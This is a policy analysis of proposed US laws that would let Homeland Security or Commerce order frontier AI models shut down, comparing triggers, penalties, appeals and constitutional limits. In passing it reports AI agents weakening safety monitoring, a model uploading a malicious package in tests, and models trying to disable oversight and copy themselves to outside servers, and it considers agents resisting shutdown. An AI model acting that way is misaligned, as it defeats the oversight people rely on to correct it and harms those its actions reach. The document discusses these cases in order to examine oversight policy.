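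The Act also gives Commerce less control over what happens after an order than Homeland Security would have. If a corrective action could remove the danger, the order must describe it, but the developer could leave the model off instead. The emergency section does not require the developer to preserve weights, notify users or confirm compliance, and it does not require Commerce to check. The Secretary could make record-keeping a condition of continued use, but that would give a developer little reason to keep records if the order had suspended the model completely.

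The FRONTIER Act is more thorough about copies and successors. An order would normally cover modified versions of the suspended model and any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without these provisions, a developer could make a few changes to a suspended model and release it under a new name.

Developers often use one model to generate training data for the next, so under the provision on outputs, an order against the first model could also stop the second, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the second. The provision would not cover a model that the developer had finished before the order, although the Secretary could add it by amendment. It would also not normally cover a rival that had copied the suspended model's abilities by training on its answers, because the rival would not be acting in concert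 with the developer.

SAFE would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a model in an emergency. Hashim and colleagues, describing the discussion draft, call this a power to issue "halting orders". Sara Jacobs's office, announcing the earlier outline, described it as "targeted" authority "to stop dangerous models", with civil penalties for violations of the bill. Both descriptions fit a full shutdown. "Targeted" might mean that the Secretary could act against one model without touching a company's others, or restrict some uses of a model while allowing the rest. The sponsors do not explain in their announcement which they mean or give amounts for the penalties.

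SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could make compliance much easier to check. But most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, so Commerce might have to issue its first halting orders before the evaluators are in place.

### Building the means of shutdown in advance

An order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to write rules obliging developers to maintain the technical ability to take all four actions listed above. The FRONTIER Act contains no such duty. Its closest provision would require large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Commerce could therefore issue an order to a company that had not worked out how to comply.

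The duty may still be needed even though Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June without any law requiring it to be able to. Those models were products on servers the company controlled, and neither was resisting. An agent may work for days across many machines, start other agents and hold passwords to outside systems, so stopping the process an engineer is watching may leave the others running.

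A model might also interfere with the shutdown. In the incidents OpenAI described in October, agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while following routine instructions, which suggests that a shutdown control should be kept where the company's agents cannot alter it. The bill does not specify this. It requires a "technical capability" without specifying how quickly it must work or whether it must work against a system that is trying to defeat it. CISA could specify both in its rules. The separate standards it must publish on how to shut a system down would be voluntary.

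The graduated framework that Homeland Security must consider when it writes the rules includes these measures:

- throttling, which means slowing the model down or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

With the milder measures, a developer that suspected its coding agents were probing outside networks could remove their internet access and let them keep working on local files while engineers investigated. This would be much easier to justify on thin evidence than a shutdown, and much easier to reverse. But Homeland Security only has to consider the framework, and could require only the four basic actions. Developers might then be unable to do anything milder when an order came.

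The bill's text lets CISA update only the definitions of covered entity and covered technology, so the four kinds of security incident it covers would stay as Congress wrote them. Roll Call, however, reported that CISA would also write rules on which incidents the bill covers.

The bill does not require developers to test their shutdown mechanisms or to show the government before an emergency that they work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an unsigned blog post for corporate risk officers, calls an order that nobody can execute "a paper control". It recommends that organizations document how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else stops working, and then rehearse. According to the post, California officials recommended in November that the state pair a shutdown power with verified containment protocols. This advice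 is sensible regardless of the source's authority, and Homeland Security could adopt it by requiring developers to run a drill every year.

### Penalties

Both July bills set a much higher maximum penalty for defying an emergency order than for breaking their other rules.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking the required shutdown capability | Up to $2 million a day | No such duty |
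| Violating an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
| Willfully violating an order | No criminal penalty | A fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both |
| Who can face a civil penalty for violating an order | The covered entity | The developer and anyone else bound by the order |
| How the government imposes it | Homeland Security, after notice and a chance for a hearing | A suit by the Attorney General |

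The two bills count violations differently, so the Kill Switch Act's higher maximum may not mean a larger penalty. Its $20 million maximum applies to each day on which a violation occurs. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is up to $10 million "per violation per day", according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office. If an order under the FRONTIER Act covered three models and the developer kept all of them running, the government could argue that the developer had committed three violations and owed up to $30 million a day.

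Even the maximum penalty of $20 million a day might not deter the largest companies. It adds up to $7.3 billion a year, and a developer that earned more than that from a model would take in more each day than it was fined. Its profit would be smaller than its revenue, and openly defying the government would cause it other problems, but some companies might treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. For a company that had just reached the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, the penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the technology.

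The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties would probably deter the largest companies more than its fines. The criminal penalties apply to anyone who willfully violates an order, or who willfully directs or induces someone else to violate one. An executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running could go to prison, and the engineers would have a strong reason to refuse.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the $20 million maximum penalty applies to any violation of the emergency section. A developer that shut its model down but failed to notify users could face the same penalty as one that left it running. That is unlikely, because the Secretary would have to consider factors including the gravity of the violation, the developer's culpability and its good-faith efforts to comply.

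A more serious problem is the bill's exemption for violations that a developer corrects within 30 days of discovery. It covers minor violations and any "technical defect that results in a violation". The bill does not define that phrase, and a broken shutdown mechanism is a technical defect in the ordinary sense, though the drafters may have been thinking of paperwork errors. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown and the mechanism failed, the developer could argue that it had 30 days to repair the mechanism without penalty, even though the model was still running. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the exemption.

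Penalties also take time, so in an emergency the government would want a court to compel obedience. Both bills let it sue before a violation has happened. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". The FRONTIER Act is stronger because the court must require compliance if the government shows that someone has violated an order or is about to. The government would not have to prove irreparable harm, which a party seeking an injunction normally must prove.

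### Models that run in several places

Large developers often sell a model through cloud companies as well as directly. In some arrangements, the developer rents the cloud company's machines and still controls the model. In others, the cloud company runs its own copy, and the developer may need that company's help to switch it off.

The Kill Switch Act is unclear about which copies of a model must be shut down. Its shutdown duty applies to the technology "of such covered entity", which could mean every copy the developer has licensed or only those it operates. An emergency order goes to the covered entity "at issue". If one cloud service lost control of a model, a second cloud company offering the same model could object that it had suffered no incident. Homeland Security might then have to rely on the developer's contracts to stop the other copies. The department could not directly order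 any host below the bill's revenue threshold to stop running the model.

A single order under the FRONTIER Act could reach more of these companies. A cloud company that served the model under contract would probably count as acting in concert with the developer, but the order would bind it only if it knew about the order. Commerce would therefore need an up-to-date list of hosts, which the Act does not expressly require developers to supply.

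No order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer could remove its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, which would slow the spread. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, many people use even open-weight models through commercial hosts, and stopping the main hosts might prevent much of the ordinary use. It would not stop the person officials would have most reason to worry about, a well-equipped attacker who had kept a copy. An order also cannot recall weights that a thief has stolen or that a model has copied to outside servers. It is therefore most useful before the weights leave the developer's control.

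Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has installed a program on someone else's computer, the program can keep running after the model stops running. Switching off Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed the malicious package it uploaded to a public repository during Anthropic's tests. Homeland Security might be able to order a developer to help with the cleanup, since its power extends to any proportionate "action", but an order under the FRONTIER Act can only suspend or restrict the developer's work with the model.

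### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent users

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort patient messages by urgency. If the model stops without warning, staff can go back to reading every message, but only if the hospital still has enough people who know how. A utility might manage for several days without a model that helps schedule repairs, but it might not manage for an hour without one that controls its equipment.

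The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but not when it issues an order. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which, read literally, leaves out the harm from the shutdown itself. The bill allows the Secretary to consider that harm too, and a sensible Secretary would, but the drafters could easily require it.

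Moving users to an earlier version is the most promising way to limit the disruption. To do this, the developer must have kept that version ready and have enough computing power to take over the traffic. Customers may also have built their software around features that the older model lacks. The older model may also have the same fault. Anthropic found that its older models could reproduce the exploit that led to the June controls, so switching to one of them would have restored service without removing the ability that had alarmed the government.

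The FRONTIER Act instead lets an order treat categories of users differently. Commerce could suspend a model for the public and let hospitals keep using it. This would make sense if the danger came from malicious users, since a hospital is unlikely to ask for help with a weapon. But if the model itself were behaving unpredictably, hospitals and power companies might be the worst places to leave it running.

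Officials and developers may also not know who depends on a model. A hospital often buys software from a company that buys access to the model from someone else, so the developer may not know that the hospital uses it. The Kill Switch Act's duty to notify users applies only "to the extent practicable", and only after the order is issued, so some users could learn about the order when their software stops working. The FRONTIER Act does not require the developer to notify users.

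Organizations that depend on someone else's model can prepare for a shutdown by arranging fallbacks. Bureau of AI advises companies in this position to work out what would happen to their operations if the government shut the model down. This seems wise even if Congress passes no new law, since Fable 5's customers lost access to it overnight in June under an existing law.

### Homeland Security or Commerce

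The choice of agency partly follows from the triggers. Homeland Security would act after an incident, and CISA's experience responding to cyberattacks is useful for working out what happened and checking that it has stopped. Commerce would act on a forecast of catastrophe, which requires people who can judge what a model can do, and that is closer to CAISI's work.

CISA's contacts with utilities and public services also make it better placed to find out what a shutdown would break. Another argument for Homeland Security is that Commerce, whose job is to promote American business, might hesitate to switch off a leading American product. The June controls are evidence against this, since Commerce acted against Anthropic within days of the model's release.

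The events of June do not clearly support the case for Commerce's expertise either, since Anthropic's account of CAISI's testing is hard to reconcile with the decision to impose the controls. The department has experts, but the FRONTIER Act would not require the Secretary to follow their advice.

Either agency would need more specialists. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also have let the center pay "critical technical experts" above the usual government pay limits, which matters because the government competes for them with the companies it would regulate.

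The July FRONTIER Act includes neither the money nor the hiring power. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The Kill Switch Act gives CISA no new money or hiring power either, although the agency would have just 90 days to define which companies the law covers and write the rules on shutdown capability. Unless Congress provides funds separately, both agencies might have to depend on the developer's engineers to explain what a model was doing and whether it had stopped.

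Whichever department takes the lead will need the other's knowledge. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consult the Commerce Secretary before issuing an order, but the FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult only the Under Secretary, who works in the same department. Commerce could therefore suspend a model that hospitals and utilities rely on without asking CISA how that would affect them. Requiring Commerce to consult CISA, except when even a short delay would be dangerous, would fix this without moving the power to another agency.

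## Time limits, appeals and safeguards against misuse

The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for emergency orders, so an order would last until Homeland Security lifted it or a court set it aside. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last up to 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary renewed it. A developer could challenge a Kill Switch order in court almost immediately, but the FRONTIER Act would bar most court challenges until Commerce had issued a final order.

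The table shows the latest day for each step, counting from the day the developer receives the order and assuming both sides use all their allotted time. The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency decisions.

| Day | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | No warning required | Warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
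| 2 | Developer must petition for reconsideration | |
| 3 | | Commerce must send the order to Congress |
| 7 | Homeland Security must answer, or the petition fails | |
| 10 | | Developer must ask for a hearing |
| 40 | | Commerce must hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | | Provisional order ends unless a final order replaces it |
| 60 | Developer must file in the D.C. Circuit | |
| 135 | | Final order ends unless Commerce renews it |
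| Later | Order continues until the department or a court ends it | Each renewal lasts up to 90 days |

### How an order ends

Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to respond, after which an unanswered request counts as refused. This stops the department from delaying a court challenge by leaving the request undecided, since courts often decline to review a decision that an agency is still reconsidering.

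The developer would have more trouble if it found and fixed the fault only after three months. The order need not have included conditions for getting the model back, and the deadlines for reconsideration and court review would both have passed. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and perhaps sue if the Secretary refused, but the bill does not guarantee an answer. Congress could solve this by giving developers the right to apply again when the facts change.

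Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the imminent catastrophic risk has passed. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days, though the Secretary can quickly reject a repeat application that contains nothing new. In June, by contrast, four members of Congress had to write to Lutnick to ask what criteria would be used to decide when access to Anthropic's models could return.

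The Act also makes Commerce responsible for keeping an order in force. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding its outcome. If Commerce misses the hearing deadline by more than a few days, the provisional order expires and the Secretary can't replace it. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against much the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

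This protects developers from delay, but it could put a dangerous model back online because an understaffed department missed a deadline. Letting a judge grant one short extension would reduce that risk without giving Commerce an easy way to stall.

A suspension could still last for years, because the Act does not limit the number of renewals. The Secretary must make a new written finding for each renewal, based on the facts at the time. The developer does not get another hearing, but it can challenge every renewal in court.

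### Hearings and access to a court

The Kill Switch Act provides no hearing on the order itself, though it does provide one before Homeland Security can fine a developer. A company would therefore have a better chance to defend itself against a small fine than against the shutdown of its main product. Its first chance to argue its case outside the department would be in the D.C. Circuit.

That court could pause the order while it considered the case. The bill sets no standard for how closely the judges should examine the department's decision, so they would probably apply the usual test for agency decisions, which is whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. Appeals courts normally work from the agency's records instead of hearing witnesses. Without an earlier hearing, those records might contain little of the developer's side beyond its petition.

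At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in the federal rules for suspending contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary, who issues the order, can also choose the hearing officer.

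The duty to hand over information has no exception for classified material. This would have helped Anthropic in June, when officials offered it only verbal evidence. But intelligence agencies might refuse to let the Secretary use their best evidence if a company would then see it. Congress could deal with this by letting lawyers with security clearances examine the evidence on the developer's behalf.

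The weakest part of the Act's procedure is that no court may review or pause a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days and let the order expire without replacing it, and no court would ever decide whether the suspension met the Act's requirements. The summary from Representative Trahan's office mentions court review but leaves out this restriction.

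The bar would have mattered in June. If Lutnick had issued a provisional order on June 12 and Anthropic had requested a hearing the same day, Commerce would have had until July 12 to decide. Lutnick withdrew the actual controls on June 30, so Anthropic might have gotten its models back before the decision and never had an ordinary case to bring.

An exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether a company could use it to argue that the Secretary had applied a valid law to punish the company's political views. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear that argument anyway, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding claims against individual orders to the exception.

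Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible. The developer can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Judges can normally pause a decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm while waiting. Under the Act, the district court can pause a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read strictly, this would require the developer to win its case before it could get a pause.

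### Disclosure to Congress and the public

The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to report each order to Congress, naming the developer and describing the incident, the department's determination and the actions it ordered. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the department to publish the order. An order would be unlikely to stay secret, though, because the developer would have to tell the model's users about it where practicable.

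Commerce would have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days, tell them within a week of an order ending, and report on its use of the power at least twice a year. It would also have to publish final orders and renewals, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but not provisional orders. Customers who lost access for 45 days under a provisional order might therefore never see the government's reasons, although committee members from both parties would.

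### Procedures in SAFE and MONITOR

Sara Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process" in its announcement of SAFE but does not say how long an order to halt a model could last or how a developer could appeal it. The sponsors will need to settle both points before they introduce the bill, especially because the emergency power would take effect long before most of the other measures.

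Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, promises "commonsense regulations", which leaves open how a developer could contest a refusal and what happens if the regulator never decides. The most useful safeguard would be a deadline after which the developer could go ahead, roughly as in Romney's 2024 bill.

### FRONTIER's exclusivity rule

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), AI law researcher Charlie Bullock lists the main provisions on catastrophic risk in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. His list does not include an emergency power. Obernolte and Trahan apparently added section 8 after the controls in the June draft, along with a clause to stop the government from avoiding it.

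The clause makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal officer, including the President, may restrict a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that "purpose or effect" if the risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for it. Another law can authorize such an action only if it expressly refers to section 8. An action that breaks the rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue immediately.

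Naming the President matters because a president might claim constitutional power to act without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, which courts still follow, treats presidential power as weakest when Congress has forbidden the action.

The clause probably would not have barred the June controls. They restricted Anthropic's deployment of its models, which meets the first part of the test. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, not a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Commerce could have argued that section 8 didn't apply because it had acted for a different reason.

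Anthropic's best answer would have been that the letter did not give the whole reason. Sacks had publicly said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon, and the FRONTIER Act counts help with cyber weapons as a possible source of catastrophic risk. A court might have agreed that this danger was a substantial part of the decision. But the court would have had to look beyond the reason stated in the letter, which judges hesitate to do in national security cases, and then decide whether officials had feared harm on the scale the Act requires.

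Under this rule, a Secretary who believes a catastrophe is coming must meet section 8's requirements, but one who cites a smaller danger may use export law, with no hearing or expiry date. An official with weak evidence would therefore have a reason to cite the smaller danger. Congress could close this gap by applying section 8 to any order against a named developer's model that is based on what the model can do. Section 8 would then need a second trigger for dangers such as foreign espionage, or the government might have no lawful way to respond to them.

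The clause could also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that the clause removed Homeland Security's power to act on incidents that pointed to an imminent catastrophe but left its power to act on lesser ones. A short cross-reference in the Kill Switch Act would prevent this.

Anthropic's draft bill apparently has a similar feature. It would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Anthropic had just been through the June controls, so it would have good reason to want one agency and one set of rules.

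### The misuse objection

Political appointees would issue these orders, and only a few companies build the models they could shut down. Several weeks offline might be enough to hurt one of those companies, even if the administration later lost in court, since customers can switch to a rival the same day. The threat of an order alone could also make a company change its models' answers or its executives' public statements.

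*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) presents the conservative version of this objection, warning in its full headline that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The article mostly summarizes the bill and does little to develop the argument. A fuller version would start with the fact that every later administration would inherit the power. Republicans who trust the current Secretary would have to trust a future Democratic one too. Many already distrust CISA, which they accuse of pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts.

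Civil libertarians can cite Anthropic's case as a precedent for misuse. After the company refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, The Hill reported. Schiff called the Pentagon's attempt to punish the company a "hostile, dictatorial kind of an act", according to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance*. Those measures mainly threatened Anthropic's government business, but an emergency order could cut it off from all its customers, including people who use its models to write, study and argue about politics. Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the executive branch power over the release of every advanced model, so his complaint also applies to his bill.

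The Kill Switch Act is particularly open to misuse by a hostile administration. One of its examples of loss of control is a system that disobeys its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting, but the bill does not define "operator" or settle which of the two counts when they disagree. If the Pentagon ordered a model it ran to help select targets, and the model refused because its developer had trained it to, officials could say that it had disobeyed its operator. The developer would reply that the model was pursuing the goal the developer had intended. The military could therefore try to use the limits that caused its dispute with Anthropic as grounds for an emergency order.

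A court might reject that reading, and any order would still have to be proportionate. The developer could also get to the D.C. Circuit quickly. But court review helps less when the trigger is this broad, because the judges would mainly ask whether one of the listed incidents had occurred. The title of Bureau of AI's post, "Emergency AI Powers Need Triggers Before They Need Courts", is right in this case. The drafters should state that a refusal the developer intended is not a loss of control.

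Neither a refusal nor an offensive political opinion would meet the FRONTIER Act's trigger, since these would rarely threaten mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company would have to invent a catastrophic threat, give the reasons for it in a document that opposition members of Congress would receive within three days, and prepare to defend them at a hearing. This protects companies much better, but its weakness is that a provisional order might never come before a judge.

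The duty to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security would not add much protection. The bill establishes the position inside a definition, which supports the complaint in the title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and an official who owes the job to the Secretary is unlikely to offer much resistance.

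The main reply to the misuse objection is that the government can already do much of what these bills would authorize, with fewer rules. Bullock criticizes the June controls for resting on laws not designed for frontier AI and for giving Anthropic "no due process". A law that requires evidence and sets time limits could leave companies better protected than they are now, but only if it replaces the current improvised procedure. The Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity rule, so it would add a new power and leave the old ones in place. The FRONTIER Act would replace the old powers only when officials admitted that they were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

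Some consumer advocates accept that trade. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, Trahan's office quotes the group's Nicholas Garcia as saying that the frontier "needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails". Voluntary arrangements can also be misused, because an official who asks a company for a favor does not have to explain the request to a court.

### Clear authorization by Congress

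The June controls were vulnerable to the major questions doctrine, the rule that agencies need clear permission from Congress for their most important powers. Both July bills would largely remove that problem because they expressly let a named official stop a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly found that agencies would need new legislation to require government approval before a model's release or to impose secrecy rules on AI research.

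The doctrine could still matter where the bills are vague. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security order any "proportionate" action and redefine each year which companies the law covers. If the department used those powers to halt all training at a company, or to cover laboratories that sell nothing, a court might require clearer authorization from Congress. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret vague terms in statutes themselves in most cases, instead of deferring to an agency's reading. This would help a developer argue for a narrow reading of "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act.

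Mark and Scher also warn that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. The July bills avoid part of this problem by letting the Secretaries issue orders without first writing a rule. But the Kill Switch Act's duty to build shutdown mechanisms depends on rules, so it may still be delayed.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. How much process a company is owed depends on what it stands to lose, how likely the government is to be wrong, and how urgently the government needs to act. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible for a system that requires approval before release, but advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

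An emergency order is more open to this challenge because a company already selling its model has contracts and income to lose, while one waiting for approval may have no right to release its model yet. But courts let the government act first and hold a hearing afterward if the danger is urgent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials stop dangerous mining immediately. Mine operators could seek relief afterward, and the government had to answer within five days.

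The Kill Switch Act also gives the Secretary five days to answer, but the Secretary can let the deadline pass without answering. Homeland Security could defend this by pointing to the developer's quick access to the D.C. Circuit. That defense is reasonable for the first week of an emergency but much weaker for an order that has lasted a year, since the developer would have no guaranteed way to show that the danger had passed.

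The FRONTIER Act's notice, hearing and expiry rules probably satisfy due process in most cases, but the Secretary, or someone the Secretary has chosen, makes all the decisions in the first 45 days. The Act also forbids a court to reconsider whether a final order is valid when the government sues to enforce it, so a developer that thinks an order is illegal must bring its own challenge rather than ignore it. This arrangement is common, but it would be harder to justify in a criminal case against an engineer who never had a chance to contest the order.

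### The First Amendment

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech. The appeals judges treated source code, which people can read, differently from object code, which mainly instructs a machine. Mark and Scher note that the case is not binding precedent and that its reasoning fits academic publication better than commercial software.

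They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It probably also protects text people produce with a model, though the model has no speech rights of its own. On this view, the best challenge to a shutdown might come from users who lost a writing tool, or from the developer on their behalf.

The government's defense would depend on the danger. If it stopped a model for attacking computer networks, it would be regulating conduct, which courts usually allow more readily than regulating speech. If it stopped a model for giving people information about weapons, the order would depend on the content of the answers and would be harder to defend. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by excluding information that people can easily find elsewhere and by allowing an order to cover only certain uses. A complete shutdown would also stop millions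 of harmless conversations, so a judge would probably ask why the government had not blocked only the dangerous answers.

An order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint. According to Mark and Scher, courts may accept a licensing system if its procedure is fair, but the government can justify a direct ban on publication only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to apply the more lenient licensing standard to approval requirements for AI models. An emergency order resembles a licensing decision in some ways, but it would also stop a service that people were already using to communicate.

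The FRONTIER Act's bar on early court review could be a serious problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system partly because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. If a court treated a provisional order under the act as a restraint on speech, 45 days without ordinary judicial review would be hard to defend. The Kill Switch Act is better on this point, though its procedures inside the agency are weaker.

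The First Amendment also bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress views they dislike. A developer could rely on that principle under either bill, but would need evidence that its views were the real reason for the order. An early hearing before a judge, limited to that claim, would let a targeted company seek relief during the first 45 days while leaving Commerce free to act quickly in a genuine emergency.

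## Why members of both parties support the authority

Only a few Republicans and Democrats have sponsored bills to allow emergency orders, despite the risk that an administration could misuse them. Three proposals that include an emergency stop have sponsors from both parties: the Kill Switch Act, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and SAFE. Together they have eleven known sponsors, five Republicans and six Democrats, in a House of 435 members.

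### Sponsors and votes

| Bill | Republicans | Democrats | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | 1 | July 23, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 3 | 3 | Early September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | 0 | 1 | December 4, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | 1 | 2 | December 4, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | 0 | 1 | December 4, 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 1 | 1 | September 29, 2025 |

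In half of these cases, the bipartisan support consists of one Republican. Roll Call named Nathaniel Moran as the only cosponsor of the Kill Switch Act when Lieu introduced it. Members can cosponsor a bill after its introduction, so the older counts may have risen. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE "the only bipartisan bill right now", referring to the three Commerce proposals under discussion in December. They add that one Republican backer does not guarantee passage.

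Support is weaker in the Senate. Hawley has sponsored S. 2938, but that bill would only require testing. No Republican has joined Schiff in sponsoring MONITOR, so no Republican senator has sponsored any of the bills with an emergency stop. Two Republicans, Romney and Jerry Moran, sponsored the 2024 bill that would have let the government block releases, but Romney has since retired.

None of the six bills is known to have had a committee or floor vote, so sponsorship is the only measure of support, and it carries much less political risk for a member than voting against party leaders. The closest comparable vote was in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trahan (2026) cites this as a narrow escape in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. But senators were deciding whether states could regulate AI, and many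 of the 99 might oppose letting a federal agency shut down a model.

Several of the sponsors had worked together before. Lieu and Obernolte led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, and in April 2026 they introduced a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals on AI standards, research and government use, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Nathaniel Moran and Beyer, who sponsor different emergency-stop bills, are starting a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. These connections help explain why the bills have sponsors in both parties. The new caucus is weak evidence of wider support, because some of its founders already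 sponsor the bills.

### Arguments that both parties make

Supporters in both parties argue most often that people must stay in control of AI. In the sponsors' announcement of the Kill Switch Act, Moran said that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Lieu pointed to AI's shift from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transportation. A person can decide whether to follow a model's advice, but an agent can act before anyone has looked at its plan, so people need some other way to stop it.

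This is a good argument for making companies build a means of shutdown, but it doesn't show that the government should decide when to use it, because a company that can switch off its own model has kept it under human control. To justify a federal order, supporters also have to show that a company might choose not to stop a dangerous model when it could. OpenAI's staff did let an evaluation continue after a warning in June, but they may have misjudged the warning rather than knowingly ignored a danger.

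National security is the other common theme. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, argued in the announcement that frontier systems would soon be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed and give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. He added that advanced models had tried, in controlled tests, to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers, and concluded that the government needs both the technical means and the legal authority to turn such systems off. This argument can appeal to members who dislike regulation, since they already accept that the government may act against threats to the country. It fits the FRONTIER Act better than the bill Chaudhry was endorsing, the Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident first.

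Supporters also stress that the government would act only in an emergency. Jacobs calls SAFE's version of the power "targeted". Lieu also wants officials to have milder options than a full shutdown. He describes himself as a progressive Democrat and Moran as a conservative Republican.

The groups that endorsed the Kill Switch Act did not agree on what counts as an emergency. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, described a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Connor Leahy of ControlAI described a power to shut systems down "when they threaten national security", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI described a power to act when a serious incident occurs. Only Steinhauser's description is close to the bill's text. Some supporters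 may therefore agree on the bill only because they have different powers in mind.

### What Republican supporters emphasize

When Moran and Lieu introduced their bill, Moran said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." He presented human control as part of that progress and called for "achievable policy". Obernolte made a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", keep the United States ahead in AI, and focus on the largest developers and most advanced models.

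Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, made a business argument for the Kill Switch Act when he endorsed it. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. He argued that developers that can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster, enter markets where mistakes have worse consequences, and win customers from rivals that cannot.

If Beall is right, companies already have a reason to build reliable shutdown mechanisms, so it is less obvious why Congress should require them to. His best answer would be that customers can't easily check whether a mechanism works. A hospital choosing between two AI systems has only each company's assurance, so the company with the better mechanism may get no credit for it. A common legal standard could make those assurances believable. But this argument, too, supports the duty to build a mechanism more than the power to order its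 use, because investors or customers might consider a product riskier if a cabinet secretary could switch it off.

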